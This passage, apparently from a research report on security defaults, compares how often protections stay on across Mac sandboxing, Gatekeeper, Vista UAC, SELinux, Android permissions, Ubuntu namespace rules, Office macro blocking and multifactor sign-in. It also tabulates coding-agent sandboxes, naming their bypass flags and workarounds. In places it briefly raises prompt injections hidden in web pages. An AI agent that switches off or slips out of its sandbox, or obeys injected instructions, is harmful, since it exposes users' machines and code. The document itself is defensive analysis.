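Once developers had to use the sandbox, they mostly seem to have used it sensibly. Blochberger and colleagues inspected the programs with the most entitlements and found nothing suspicious. But a compulsory sandbox can weaken over time without anyone switching it off. Blochberger and colleagues also found that, as developers updated their programs, they added more than twice as many entitlements as they removed. The Eclectic Light Company likewise describes programs gaining access to more and more outside resources, which makes their sandboxes less effective.

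### Developers who left the store

Requiring sandboxing in the Mac App Store gives developers a reason to distribute their software outside it. Panic, a Mac software company, took its web-design editor Coda out of the store in 2014 after struggling to make a new version work in the sandbox. Bare Bones Software, which makes the text editor BBEdit, stayed for a time but offered a reduced product. According to iMore's *The Mac App Store and the trouble with sandboxing*, the store version of one Bare Bones program lacked the command-line tools and couldn't save changes to files the user didn't own. Customers could get around both limits by downloading extra files from the company's website. iMore adds that some audio recorders and many programs that rely on plug-ins couldn't be in the store at all.

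Leaving wasn't always permanent. BBEdit also left, and headlines in *Posts Tagged “Sandboxing”* date its return to April 2019, this time with a subscription.

Some developers stayed out of the Mac App Store for reasons other than the sandbox. MacRumors (2016) reported a survey in which 35% of Mac developers sold only outside the store. The complaints it describes concern Apple's 30% share of revenue, the lack of free trials and the difficulty of talking to reviewers. Apple had tied the sandbox to the store, so developers who left because of the store's terms also left the sandbox. On the iPhone at that time, the App Store was the only official way to reach customers, so the same kind of rule covered nearly all developers.

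### Gatekeeper and the price of an override

Gatekeeper is the part of macOS that controls whether a downloaded program may start. It checks that a registered developer signed the program, that nobody has altered it since, and that Apple has notarised it, which includes a malware scan. Apple has required notarisation since macOS Catalina in 2019. Pastukhova and colleagues write that from macOS Ventura onwards Gatekeeper repeats the check at every launch, not just the first. Gatekeeper doesn't confine a program that passes, so it complements a sandbox but can't replace one.

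For years, Mac users could override the system's refusal to run a program by holding down the Control key, clicking the program and choosing "Open". Apple removed that shortcut in macOS Sequoia in September 2024. Users must now allow a blocked program on the Privacy & Security page of the system settings. Apple said it wanted users to review security information before they let the program run. Criminals had also been using the old shortcut, and their fake installers often included a picture showing victims where to click.

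The change moved Gatekeeper from "on unless switched off" towards "on with a difficult override". Users can still run the same programs, but with more effort, even when installing a hobbyist's harmless program that Apple has never scanned. The change does more good than harm only if people being tricked into installing malware give up at the extra steps more often than people installing harmless programs do. That is plausible but not guaranteed, because criminals can write longer instructions for their victims.

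### The initial settings of today's agents

Protections in coding agents vary in strength in a similar way. Their makers change settings often, so each entry below is dated. The entries for Cursor, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and OpenClaw describe earlier releases, and later versions may differ.

| Harness and date | Sandbox on at first use? | What it limits | Who can turn it off |
|---|---|---|---|
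| Codex, May–June 2026 | Yes | Writing outside the project and temporary folders; network access | The user, unless an administrator forbids it |
| Claude Code, June 2026 | No; it asks before editing files or running commands | Writing outside the project; network access, once the user turns the sandbox on | The user |
| Cursor, October 2025 | Yes, on Macs | Writing outside the project; network access | The user, unless an administrator forbids it |
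| Gemini CLI, late 2025 | No, unless the user has switched off permission prompts | Mainly writing outside the project, in the standard Mac version | The user |
| GitHub Copilot CLI, September 2025 | No; it asks before editing files or running commands | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| OpenClaw, early 2026 | No, for the owner's own sessions | Depends on how the owner sets it up | The owner |

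Codex's sandbox is on by default and easy to switch off. In the Codex app, the user picks "Full access" from a menu under the message box, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. The command-line option `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` has a name that might deter users, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* also lists a short form, `--yolo`. Both methods take much less effort than going through the system settings, as Apple requires.

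OpenAI has made some overrides harder for the agent than for the user. The default sandbox lets the agent read, but not change, any subfolder of Codex settings in the project folder. An employer can also make the sandbox compulsory for staff. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows an administrator's file that permits only the sandboxed modes.

Codex's default has also depended on the operating system. In September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows, so users there had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. OpenAI has since built one. On Linux, OpenAI advises users to install a separate sandboxing program first, and Codex shows a warning if it is missing.

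Claude Code's permission prompts are on by default, while its sandbox is optional. Anthropic calls the sandbox safe but "high-maintenance", because users have to configure it for each new capability and it blocks access that some tasks need. That is a reasonable argument against making it compulsory. But it also means that users who are tired of prompts can avoid them more easily by disabling them all with a single option, which is unsafe, than by setting up the sandbox.

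### How many people use a sandbox

The best available figure for voluntary use of isolation comes from an informal online survey in *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper about a new sandbox for Macs. Of 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents. Of those users, 26 (38%) ran their agents in an isolated environment, seven had tried one and stopped, and 35 had never used one.

The sample is small and not random. Prasakis recruited people through his own professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and a course at the Georgia Institute of Technology. A third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity, so he thinks the true rate is probably much lower. Even a random sample of 68 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

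The 38% figure is also biased in the other direction. Respondents mostly named sandboxing tools that are separate products, such as Docker Sandboxes and full virtual machines. Of the 35 people who had "never" used an isolated environment, seven said one of their reasons was that their agent's built-in sandbox was enough. Counting those seven as protected raises the share to 49%. The share could be even higher, because 26 respondents used Codex, and some may have been in its sandbox without thinking of it as one. The 38% is best read as the share who took extra steps to get a sandbox.

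The 35 non-users could give more than one reason for not using a sandbox, and 21 said they had never considered one. Eleven didn't know of a good option, nine thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort, and only four had looked into it and found it too difficult. A default could reach most of those who had never considered a sandbox, since they haven't decided against it.

Users may not keep a sandbox on just because it is the default. Among the 33 people who had used a sandbox, the most common complaints were having to set everything up from scratch and trouble with network connections. Eight people reported each. Every user of a sandbox that is on by default would face these problems unless the harness maker solved them first.

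### What wider use might be worth

The share of people who use a sandbox matters as much as its quality. Suppose a sandbox stops 90% of the attacks on anyone who uses it. If 40% of people use it, roughly the share in Prasakis's survey, it prevents 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of all attacks. If it is on by default and 88% keep it on, as with UAC, it prevents 0.9 × 0.88 = 79%. If it is compulsory, it prevents 90%. In this example, turning the sandbox on by default raises the share of attacks prevented by 43 percentage points, and then making it compulsory adds only 11 more.

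None of these inputs measures how well agent sandboxes work. The calculation also assumes that attacks fall evenly on people with and without the sandbox, that the default version is as strict as the one people choose, and that attackers don't adapt. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Prevented at 40% use | Prevented at 88% use |
|---|---|---|
| Original sum | 36% | 79% |
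| Cautious people choose the sandbox, so the 40% face only 20% of attacks; reckless people switch it off, so the 12% without it face 40% | 18% | 54% |
| The default sandbox is looser and stops only 50% of attacks | 36% | 44% |
| Once most people have the sandbox, attackers find another way to carry out a third of the attacks it blocks | 36% | 53% |

The default still does better in each case, but sometimes by much less. A default sandbox that 88% of people keep has to stop about 41% of attacks to match an excellent one that 40% choose. A harness maker can therefore loosen the rules a lot, though not without limit, to keep people from switching the sandbox off.

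If reckless users face 40% of attacks, the case for compulsory protection also becomes much stronger. Covering these users would raise the total from 54% to 90%, assuming they don't move to a harness without a sandbox.

The 88% may be the least reliable number in the calculation. Vista's users had to search for the off switch, while a Codex user can turn off the sandbox by typing `--yolo`. The calculation would also count someone as fully protected if they left the sandbox on but approved every request to go outside it.

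Protections are also less reliable against repeated attacks. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A defence that stops 90% of attacks may therefore protect far fewer than 90% of people, especially when an attacker can easily hide the same instructions in thousands of web pages.

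## Software that breaks when a protection is switched on

In mid-2006, while Microsoft was still testing Vista, Hiskey, who ran the UAC programme, asked testers in *Reducing Elevation Prompts in RC1* to report programs that kept requesting administrator rights, and admitted that there were far too many prompts. One reader replied that Visual Basic 6, an old Microsoft programming tool, didn't work properly without those rights. Its prompts had annoyed this reader so much that they had turned UAC off for the whole computer.

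Software breaks under a new limit when it relies on access that its task does not require. On Windows, this happened largely because developers assumed that every user was an administrator. *Windows Vista Application Development Requirements for User Account Control Compatibility* (Allen, 2007) describes programs that would not start for non-administrators, even though they did nothing that needed administrator rights. Other programs it describes requested every kind of access to a protected location.

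When a protection removes access that legitimate software used, someone has to keep that software working or manage without it. Whoever chooses the default largely decides who bears this compatibility burden. The operating-system vendor can write workarounds, the developer can rewrite the program, or a company's administrator can test programs and set up exceptions. Otherwise, the user loses a feature or wastes time.

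### Compatibility fixes in Vista

Microsoft did much of the work itself. Hiskey's team changed Windows where it had required administrator rights without good reason. For example, the team let standard users install all critical updates at once, but not choose among them or remove any, so malware that used this ability could only make the computer safer.

Microsoft wrote shims for other companies' programs. A shim is a set of rules and code that Windows applies to a particular program so that it gets the response it was designed to receive. In Hiskey's example, a program is written to run only on Windows XP, so the shim reports that the computer is running XP. Shims did not grant administrator rights.

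Vista also redirected files. Allen describes a program that tries to save its settings in `C:\Program Files\Contoso\Settings.ini`, where a standard user can't write. Windows saved the file in a folder private to that user instead and redirected the program's later requests there. The program kept working, and the protected folder stayed unchanged.

Test versions of Vista anonymously reported which programs caused prompts, and the team studied the data every week to decide what to fix first. Early fixes covered a popular webcam program and the updater for Microsoft's Messenger, both of which had asked for administrator rights at every logon. Hiskey reported a "VERY high percentage" of successful shims without giving a number. But the team could fix only the programs it knew about, so popular software probably benefited more than, say, a program one company had written for its own accounts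 department. A tester also found that redirection worked for one chat program but failed for another.

Shims also weakened the pressure that UAC's prompts had put on developers, because developers had no reason to fix a program that ran without visible problems. Microsoft limited this effect by not redirecting files for 64-bit programs, or for programs whose developers had declared what rights they needed, so redirection helped old software but most new software had to work within the full restrictions. Allen warned developers not to rely on redirection in later versions of Windows, yet Windows 11 still includes it.

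### SELinux in Fedora and Android

Another way to reduce breakage is to protect less. SELinux, which the US National Security Agency released in 2000, adds a second set of permission checks to Linux. Normally, a program can do whatever its user's account may do. Under SELinux, a policy also lists what each kind of program may do, and the kernel refuses everything else, even to a program running as the administrator. Whoever writes the policy therefore has to know every file and connection that a program legitimately needs.

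Fedora, a free version of Linux sponsored by Red Hat, first included SELinux in May 2004. Its "strict" policy tried to cover the whole system, and testers ran into so many failures that the final release came with SELinux switched off. Six months later, the next release turned it on with a "targeted" policy that confined about a dozen services, such as web servers, and left almost everything else unrestricted.

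The retreat was sensible because services like these accept connections from strangers, which makes them easy to attack, and do much the same job on every machine, so somebody can write rules for them. But many administrators still switched SELinux off. Installation guides for commercial server software often told them to, and switching it off took only one line in a settings file. Reliable figures on how many did so are hard to find.

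Android took about 16 months to enforce SELinux fully. Android 4.3, released in 2013, ran it in permissive mode, which records what the policy would have blocked but allows it. Android 4.4 then enforced the policy on a few powerful system services, and Android 5.0 enforced it on everything in November 2014. Google and the phone makers supplied the system software, so when something failed they could fix either the software or the policy before the phone went on sale. They also gave ordinary owners no way to turn SELinux off. Fedora's developers had neither advantage, so gradual introduction alone can't explain Android's success.

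### Android's run-time permissions

Google had less control over other companies' apps. Up to Android 5, users had to accept every permission an app requested at installation or do without the app. *DPerm* (2017) cites research in which about a third of apps had more permissions than they needed. Android 6.0, released in October 2015, introduced run-time permissions. Apps now had to ask before using the camera, for example, and users could refuse or change their minds later.

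To keep old apps working, Google applied the new rules according to each app's target version, the version of Android its developer declares it was built for. Apps that targeted Android 6.0 or later had to ask for permissions as they ran, while those that targeted older versions still got all their permissions at installation. *Runtime Permission Issues in Android Apps* (2021) explains that owners of newer phones could withdraw permissions from old apps. This protected only people who thought to do it.

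This arrangement let developers put off the work. *DPerm* describes the conversion as "non-trivial effort", and NowSecure (2018), a mobile-security company, notes that developers could avoid such changes by declaring an older version. *Intra-Library Collusion* (Taylor, Beresford and Martinovic, 2017) found that only about 40% of popular apps supported run-time permissions. Developers had updated about 64% of the rest since Android 6.0 came out, but without adding support. These updated apps made up about 38% of the survey (0.60 × 0.64), and abandoned apps only about 22%. The figures don't show how many developers wanted to keep the data and how many hadn't done the work.

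Google eventually set a deadline, which Cunningham (2017) announced on 19 December 2017 in *Improving app security and performance on Google Play for years to come*. New apps in Google's store had to target at least Android 8.0 from August 2018, and updates to existing apps from November. Cunningham (2019), in *Expanding target API level requirements in 2019*, reports that more than 150,000 apps added run-time permissions during 2018. Some would have done so anyway. The store held more than two million apps, although many of those never asked for sensitive data.

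A developer could still escape the deadline by never updating an app. ITPro's *Google will cull out-of-date Play store apps* reports that Google announced a remedy for November 2022, requiring even neglected apps to have a fairly recent target version to remain discoverable in the store. The minimum for new apps and updates has kept rising. It reached Android 15 on 31 August 2025, according to Google's help text in a forum thread started by Pendrush (2022).

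Malicious developers can also take advantage of target versions. *A Systematic Study of Security Enforcement at Android Inter-Component Boundaries* (2026) describes a built-in Android service that checks permissions only when the app contacting it targets Android 12 or later. An attacker's app can avoid the check by declaring an older version. The store's minimum target version should now prevent this for its new apps, but apps from elsewhere don't have to meet it. The study doesn't call Google's policy wrong, since the policy keeps existing apps working, but malicious developers can benefit most from the delay in enforcing protections.

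### Ubuntu's restriction on sandboxing tools

Linux sandboxes often rely on a kernel feature called unprivileged user namespaces. It lets an ordinary program act as an administrator inside an enclosed environment without gaining an administrator's power over the rest of the machine. This makes sandboxes convenient to build, but it also gives ordinary programs access to parts of the kernel that normally only administrators can use, which makes any flaws there easier to attack. In 2023, Canonical announced a restriction on the feature in Ubuntu, its popular version of Linux, citing a Google report in which 44% of the exploits Google saw had needed the feature.

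Firefox, Chrome and many other programs use the feature, so Canonical couldn't simply switch it off. Instead, it used AppArmor, which limits Linux programs according to rule files called profiles, to allow the feature only for programs with a suitable profile. The restriction was optional when Ubuntu 23.10 came out and became the default in Ubuntu 24.04, released in April 2024.

To find out what would break, Canonical searched Ubuntu's software archive for programs that used the feature, then wrote profiles for those that needed one. Launchpad's *Unprivileged user namespace restrictions break various applications* lists dozens of these programs, including the email program Thunderbird. But profiles apply to programs at particular locations on the disk, so a program from outside the archive, or in an unexpected folder, could still fail. Ubuntu said in its announcement that the list might never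 be complete and asked developers to supply their own profiles for each release.

Users soon found that some programs wouldn't run and others had lost features, the news site OMG! Ubuntu (2024) reported. Wike, a Wikipedia reader, was one of the affected programs. Before the release, a developer testing Cockpit, a tool for managing servers, had found a worse problem, which a profile fixed. In a comment on Garcia's bug report, *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default*, the developer wrote that the restriction broke an isolation feature "absolutely crucial" for Cockpit's security.

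Bubblewrap, a small tool that starts other programs inside a sandbox, was harder to accommodate. Both Claude Code and Codex use it on Linux. Canonical gave it no profile because malware could have used bubblewrap to start itself and regain the access that the restriction had removed. An agent's sandbox needs a tool that can run any command, and such a tool can't safely be exempted from the restriction.

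The restriction therefore interfered with both agents' sandboxes. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that the default policy on Ubuntu 24.04 and later stops bubblewrap working, and a copy of Anthropic's instructions from July 2026 still includes the warning. Codex's sandbox began failing on Ubuntu after version 0.115.0, and OpenAI responded by making Codex use the system's copy of bubblewrap ahead of its bundled one.

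The two companies recommend different repairs:

| Repair | Effect on Ubuntu's protection |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: add a profile that exempts bubblewrap | Makes the exception that Canonical had declined to make |
| OpenAI: load a profile that Ubuntu supplies for bubblewrap | Keeps the general restriction and also limits the programs that bubblewrap starts |
| OpenAI, if that fails: switch the restriction off | Removes it for every program on the machine |

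OpenAI says Codex should work on Ubuntu 25.04 once the user installs bubblewrap, because that version already includes the narrower profile. Anthropic's warning, however, covers "24.04 and later". OpenAI's add-on for running Codex on rented Linux machines at GitHub automatically switches off Ubuntu's restriction so that the agent's sandbox can start. The risk is smaller there because GitHub discards each machine after the job.

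Canonical shipped the narrower profile in a July 2024 update to Ubuntu 24.04, and it broke programs packaged with Flatpak, which also uses bubblewrap. According to klo, in *Apparmor*, a password manager could no longer save its settings. Other users reported trouble with Steam and Telegram, and Ubuntu's developers withdrew the profile.

Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* acknowledges that even LXD, Canonical's own tool for running isolated Linux systems, completely disables the restriction while it runs. A forum user in *Issues in Ubuntu 26.04* (2026) found the workaround written into LXD while trying to fix a similar problem with a competing tool.

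The harness maker also has to decide what happens when its sandbox can't start. By default, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, although its ordinary permission rules still apply. An administrator can make it refuse instead. The default keeps people working, but someone who asked for a sandbox and missed the warning may think they have one.

### Agents as a compatibility problem

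Shims, target versions and AppArmor profiles all depend on identifying a program before it runs. This is much less useful with an agent, because the harness is one program but may run a compiler, then a database tool, then a script the model wrote a minute ago. A profile for the harness would have to allow anything the model might run.

Exceptions for individual tools can also undo the sandbox. Docker, which many developers use to run software in packaged environments, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic suggests letting Docker commands run outside it, but warns in the same instructions that access to Docker's control channel effectively gives access to the whole machine. If the website project's tests run in Docker, a developer who follows the advice may have removed most of the protection just to run them.

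Claude Code also has a more general exception. When the sandbox blocks a command, the model can examine the failure and request permission to run the command again outside the sandbox. The user must approve the request, and an administrator can disable the option. Nobody has to predict every exception in advance, but the user has to deal with another permission prompt in the middle of a job.

Collecting data on failures would help less than it did with Vista. Microsoft could treat its weekly list of programs as a list of things to repair. A similar list from agents would mix commands the job needed, unwise choices by the model, and prompt injections that the sandbox rightly stopped. If a harness maker automatically made exceptions for the most common failures, an attacker might get an exception by causing enough of them. Someone would have to examine the jobs in which the failures occurred,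 and those may contain customers' private code.

Vista's file redirection may transfer better, because it doesn't require anyone to know what a program is for. A harness could let commands change a temporary copy of the user's settings, so many tools would work without touching the originals. The user would still have to decide which changes to keep, and redirection wouldn't help a command that needs a real network connection.

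### Whether gradual introduction is better

A gradual introduction gives people time to repair software, but it leaves some users unprotected in the meantime. Suppose a protection would prevent 1,000 incidents a month if everyone had it. If coverage rises steadily from nobody to everybody over 36 months, half of the incidents still happen, which is 18,000. An abrupt introduction avoids this delay but may lead some people to switch the protection off for good. If 12% do so, the same share that ran Vista without UAC, 120 incidents a month continue indefinitely. The abrupt introduction then results in fewer total incidents for the first 150 months, and more after that.

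| Length of gradual introduction | Months to catch up if 12% reject the abrupt version | Months to catch up if 30% reject it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25 | 10 |
| 36 months | 150 | 60 |

This assumes that nobody rejects the gradual version. It also leaves out the harm done by the broken software, which can be enough by itself to justify a delay, and the possibility that attackers will target whoever is still unprotected. Even so, gradual introduction is not always better. The benefits of a short delay can quickly make up for the protection lost, but those of a three-year delay may not do so before the protection stops being useful.

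Android developers could update apps in Google's store without adopting run-time permissions for a little over three years, from October 2015 to November 2018. Nobody seems to have counted how many people lost private data as a result. For the first 26 months, Google announced no deadline, so developers had little reason to hurry. An earlier deadline would probably have kept most of the compatibility benefit and harmed users less.

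The amount of testing during the delay also matters. Android's permissive mode could reveal problems on every phone that ran it, whereas Ubuntu's optional period mostly tested the restriction on volunteers, which may be one reason so much still broke in Ubuntu 24.04. Ubuntu released the faulty bubblewrap profile in stages, but was already offering it to 70% of machines when klo reported the problem. Staging limits the damage only if someone notices the failures early and can stop the update.

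Switching on a protection immediately causes the least disruption for new software and new users, since they have nothing to break. Vista withheld file redirection from 64-bit programs, and Google applied its minimum to new apps three months before applying it to updates of existing ones. A harness maker could likewise turn on its sandbox immediately for new installations and on a fixed later date for existing users. New users would still run into tools like Docker that don't work in the sandbox, but they wouldn't lose a working setup.

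## Whether protective defaults reduced attacks

A default that breaks people's software is worth the trouble only if it prevents enough harm, but companies that introduce one usually publish figures that don't measure harm prevented. Some report adoption, the share of people who have the protection. In 2005, a Microsoft manager put the installation rate of Windows XP's latest big security update at just under 70%, according to eWeek. Others report blocked attempts. Microsoft (2023) wrote that it had blocked more than 4,000 password attacks per second over the past year. That number can rise because attackers try more often, even if the protection gets no better.

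The important measure of a protective default is the harm it avoids, which is the difference between the harm that occurred and the harm that would have occurred without it. Nobody can count the harm that would have occurred, so researchers have to estimate it from the same people at an earlier date, or from similar people who didn't have the protection. They also have to include every method of attack. If a default prevents 80 infections a month through email attachments, and criminals respond by infecting 60 more computers a month through fake websites, total harm has fallen by 20 infections a month.

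### Macros in Office files

A macro is a small program inside an Office document. Companies use macros to automate spreadsheets, and criminals have long used them to install malware. Office used to open a downloaded document with its macros off and show a banner with an "Enable Content" button. The criminal only had to convince the recipient that the document was important and that they had to click the button to read it.

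In February 2022, Microsoft announced that it would remove the button that let users enable macros in files from the internet. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, Windows attaches a label called the Mark of the Web to these files, and Office blocks macros in any file with that label. The new banner offers only a "Learn More" button. To run the macro, a user must open the file's properties and tick "Unblock", or save the file in a folder that Office trusts. The change replaced an easy override with a harder one, as Apple later did with Gatekeeper. Microsoft had separately announced in October 2021 that it would block XL4 macros, an older kind used in Excel.

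Users of a preview version of Office began to receive the new default in April 2022, but Microsoft withdrew it in July. The Stack reported that many users had objected that macros were extremely useful and that the ways around the block were awkward. One of them, Vince Hardwick, discovered the withdrawal when he couldn't reproduce the new warning. A Microsoft representative then confirmed that the company was acting on "feedback received" and apologised for starting the withdrawal before announcing it. Microsoft resumed the release on 27 July for Office's main update channel. The channels that many businesses use followed in October 2022 and January 2023.

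The best-known measurements come from Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022). Proofpoint sells email security, so it benefits when customers believe attackers are inventing new tricks, but it also sees a great deal of malicious email. It counted the campaigns its researchers had analysed and compared October 2021 with June 2022.

| Attachment | Change in number of campaigns |
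|---|---|
| Documents with macros | Down about 66% |
| Container files and Windows shortcuts, counted together | Up nearly 175% |
| Windows shortcuts alone | Up 1,675% |
| HTML files (web pages) | More than doubled, from a low level |

Container files, which hold other files as a ZIP file does, became popular with attackers because the Mark of the Web went on the container but not on the document inside. A victim who extracted the document would get the old banner with its "Enable Content" button. A container could also carry a shortcut that launched the malware without any macro.

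It is hard to credit the new default with the whole 66% fall. Proofpoint's period ended in June 2022, before the main release of the block on ordinary macros, so few of the intended victims can have had it by then. Attackers may have switched early because they knew the block was coming, and Microsoft was also introducing its XL4 block that year. Some of the fall may have had nothing to do with Microsoft. The criminal group behind the Emotet malware probably caused a spike in XL4 campaigns in March 2022, and its activity dropped off in April.

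The numbers are also small. Computer Weekly gives just under 70 campaigns with ordinary macros in October 2021 and just over 21 in June 2022, so a few groups changing their plans could shift the result. But October wasn't unusual. Proofpoint saw almost 700 such campaigns in 2021, Cybersecurity Dive reports, or about 58 a month, and June's figure is about 64% below that average. By 2023, macros barely appeared in the data. A change this large and lasting is good evidence that attackers abandoned macros because of Microsoft's decision, even if many did so before it took effect.

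### What attackers did instead

We can't tell from these percentages whether the total number of campaigns fell. Macro campaigns fell by 66%, while container and shortcut campaigns rose by 175%. The combined total would have fallen only if macro campaigns had initially outnumbered the others by more than about 2.7 to 1 (1.75 ÷ 0.66). This calculation assumes that no campaign belonged to both groups, but some did, because criminals put macro documents inside containers.

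Harm also depends on how well the attackers' substitute works. Suppose macro documents cause 100 infections a month, and a default prevents 66 of them. If attackers replace every lost campaign with one that works equally well, they regain all 66, and the default changes only their method. If the replacements work half as well, attackers regain 33 and infections fall to 67. Harm can therefore fall by a third while the number of attacks stays the same. A substitute that takes longer to prepare also reduces harm, because attackers can't run as many campaigns.

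There is reasonable evidence that the substitutes required more work from attackers. Proofpoint reported in a 2023 overview that criminals who had relied on predictable methods now had to keep testing new ones, and that none had become standard. According to Computer Weekly, the use of one technique, hiding malware in a web page attached to an email, rose sharply between June and October 2022, fell, and rose again from February 2023. Malicious files for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, spread in early 2023, and Emotet's operators were slow to adapt.

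But the extra work probably fell mainly on the first group to find a new method. Proofpoint found that other groups copied a successful method within weeks or months. CrowdStrike's *QakBot eCrime Campaign Leverages Microsoft OneNote Attachments* mentions advertisements on criminal forums for tools that generate malicious OneNote files, so a group with little skill could buy the technique.

It is much less clear whether the substitutes reached fewer victims. Opening a container and then a file inside it takes an extra step, and some people presumably give up or become suspicious. Proofpoint's campaign counts can't confirm this, because a campaign may involve a handful of messages or millions. Emotet was slow to adapt, yet Proofpoint (2023) reported that it sent over 25 million messages in 2022, more than twice as many as the next most prominent group.

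The Center for Internet Security found the same shift in methods. Its *Cyber Threat Actors Evading MOTW for Malware Delivery* reports that incident cases and file submissions involving containers rose 173% from 2021 to 2022 at MS-ISAC, the Center's threat-sharing service for American state and local governments. The Center is a non-profit with less reason than Proofpoint to exaggerate. Its figure includes real incidents, so some of the substitute attacks evidently needed a response. But it also includes suspicious files that people sent in for analysis, and that number can rise simply because people become more alert.

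The default almost certainly made macros, an easy and popular method of attack, much less useful. It probably reduced total infections somewhat, since criminals had reason to prefer macros and kept changing what they used instead. These counts are not enough to estimate the percentage reduction.

### The firewall in Windows XP Service Pack 2

A firewall blocks network connections that the user hasn't asked for. Windows XP had included one since 2001, but it was normally off. Microsoft turned it on by default in Service Pack 2, a free update released in August 2004. This was a good time to test whether the default reduced attacks, because worms such as Blaster had been spreading between Windows computers through the kind of connection the firewall blocked.

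Symantec, which sells antivirus software, tracked bots, which are computers that attackers control remotely. The number it detected fell from more than 30,000 a day in late July 2004 to fewer than 5,000 a day by the end of the year, according to Route Fifty's *Finally, some headway in the battle for Internet security?* (2005). CRN's *Symantec* adds that most of the drop came in mid-August and that it was especially steep on 19 August. The fall was mainly in bots that scanned two network ports (numbered entry points on a computer). The update's new firewall blocked one of these ports and limited the other to the local network. This supports Symantec's view that the update deserved much of the credit, since a general decline in crime would have affected other ports too.

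The improvement didn't last, at least by this measure. Turner, Entwisle and colleagues (2005) reported in the *Symantec Internet Security Threat Report* that the daily number of bots rose from 4,348 in December 2004 to 10,352 in the first half of 2005. They thought the new protections had caused the increase by forcing bot owners to attack more aggressively to find vulnerable computers. Bots often carry out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it fails. These attacks rose from 119 a day in the second half of 2004 to 927 a day in the first half of 2005.

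Turner and colleagues' explanation is possible but hard to check with their own data. Symantec recognised bots by their scanning, so 5,000 infected computers that scan constantly could look like more bots than 10,000 that scan occasionally. The drop in August is uncertain for the same reason, since some infected computers may have stopped scanning without being repaired. CRN also notes that the Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, estimated at about the same time that bot networks might include as many as a million machines. Schneier's *Attack Trends*, which covers the 450 networks that his security company monitored, still listed a Windows service among the two most heavily attacked targets. That ranking is based on attempted attacks, which still happen when a firewall makes them fail.

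Microsoft's data comes closer to measuring harm. Its Malicious Software Removal Tool, which most people received through automatic updates, found and deleted common malware. CRN's *Backdoors, Bots Biggest Threats To Windows* (2006) covers the results from January 2005 to March 2006. After Microsoft adjusted for how often the tool ran on each version of Windows, XP Service Pack 2 accounted for 3% of removals and the two earlier versions of XP together accounted for 63%, so the average rate for an earlier version was about ten times as high. Internet News' *Has Microsoft Made Security Strides?* reports that Microsoft claimed in July 2005 that Service Pack 2 users were 13 to 15 times less likely to be infected with some of the most common malware.

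The comparison is between people who had installed Service Pack 2 and people who hadn't. Matt Braverman, who wrote Microsoft's report, acknowledged that the update couldn't be the only reason for the gap. He said its users were also more likely to have automatic updates on and less likely to open dangerous attachments.

The adjustment for how often the tool ran may also have exaggerated the gap. For example, two computers might each catch one infection in a year. The first runs the tool automatically every month, so it has one removal in 12 runs. The second runs it only once, after its owner notices a problem, so it has one removal in one run and appears 12 times as infected. If Service Pack 2 computers ran the tool more regularly, as seems likely, the adjustment would have made them look safer than they were.

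The firewall was also only part of the update. CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004) lists better automatic updates, safer handling of email attachments and Data Execution Prevention. The update also fixed many known flaws. Some internet providers were blocking the same ports around then, and Welchia, an important worm, had been written to expire on 1 January 2004. Nobody can separate the firewall's effect from these other factors, though the pattern in the scanned ports suggests it was considerable.

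Later figures suggest a smaller but still large benefit. Rains writes in *The Microsoft Security Intelligence Report* that in the first half of 2007 the removal tool cleaned 60% fewer computers with Windows Vista than with Service Pack 2, and found 91.5% less malware on Vista than on the original XP. If both percentages use the same measure, Service Pack 2 had about 79% less malware than the original XP, or roughly one-fifth as much. Vista's advantage can't be credited to User Account Control alone, because Vista had many other new protections.

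Criminals also had methods that a firewall couldn't block. Microsoft's *Windows Malicious Software Removal Tool* (2006) reports that worms spread through email, file sharing and instant messages accounted for 35% of the computers the tool had cleaned by March 2006. The tool found malware on one computer in 311 over its first 15 months, and on one in 216 in the first half of 2007. Microsoft kept adding malware to the tool's list, so the higher rate doesn't prove that infections rose. But it does mean that the large difference between versions of Windows isn't enough to show that infections fell overall.

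### Account protections that Microsoft and Google turned on

The best-measured defaults are platform defaults that protect online accounts. A company sets these on its own servers rather than in an operating system, but this section includes them because the company can count everyone who has the protection and many of the accounts that attackers take over.

Multifactor authentication requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, estimated that it reduces the risk of compromise by 99.22%, or by 98.56% for accounts whose passwords have leaked. The researchers all worked at Microsoft and studied business accounts with suspicious activity. They estimated the effect of using multifactor authentication, not of making it a default.

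In 2017, only 0.7% of the monthly users of Microsoft's business sign-in service used multifactor authentication. Microsoft stopped charging for it in 2018, but the share had reached only 1.8% a year later, so cost was not the main obstacle. In October 2019, Microsoft began turning on a package of protections called "security defaults" for new customer organisations, and more than 80% of these organisations have kept it. Use of multifactor authentication rose above 25%, helped by changes in working habits during the pandemic, and then above 37% by November 2023.

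In 2022, Microsoft extended the package to existing organisations. Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, expected this to protect another 60 million accounts. In the year to November 2023, Microsoft turned the package on for almost seven million new and existing organisations, and over 94% of the existing ones kept it.

Google did something similar for individuals. Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reported that Google had automatically enrolled more than 150 million people in its version, 2-Step Verification, since 2021, and that it had also required more than two million YouTube creators to use it.

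Both companies reported fewer compromised accounts, but with different comparison groups:

| Who had the protection | Comparison | Period or date of report | Reported fall in compromises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's consumer accounts | The same service earlier | 2014 to 2019 | About 83% (sixfold) |
| Organisations with security defaults | All customer organisations | May 2022 | 80% |
| Organisations with security defaults | Organisations without them | November 2023 | 80% |
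| People Google enrolled automatically | Unclear | February 2022 | 50% |

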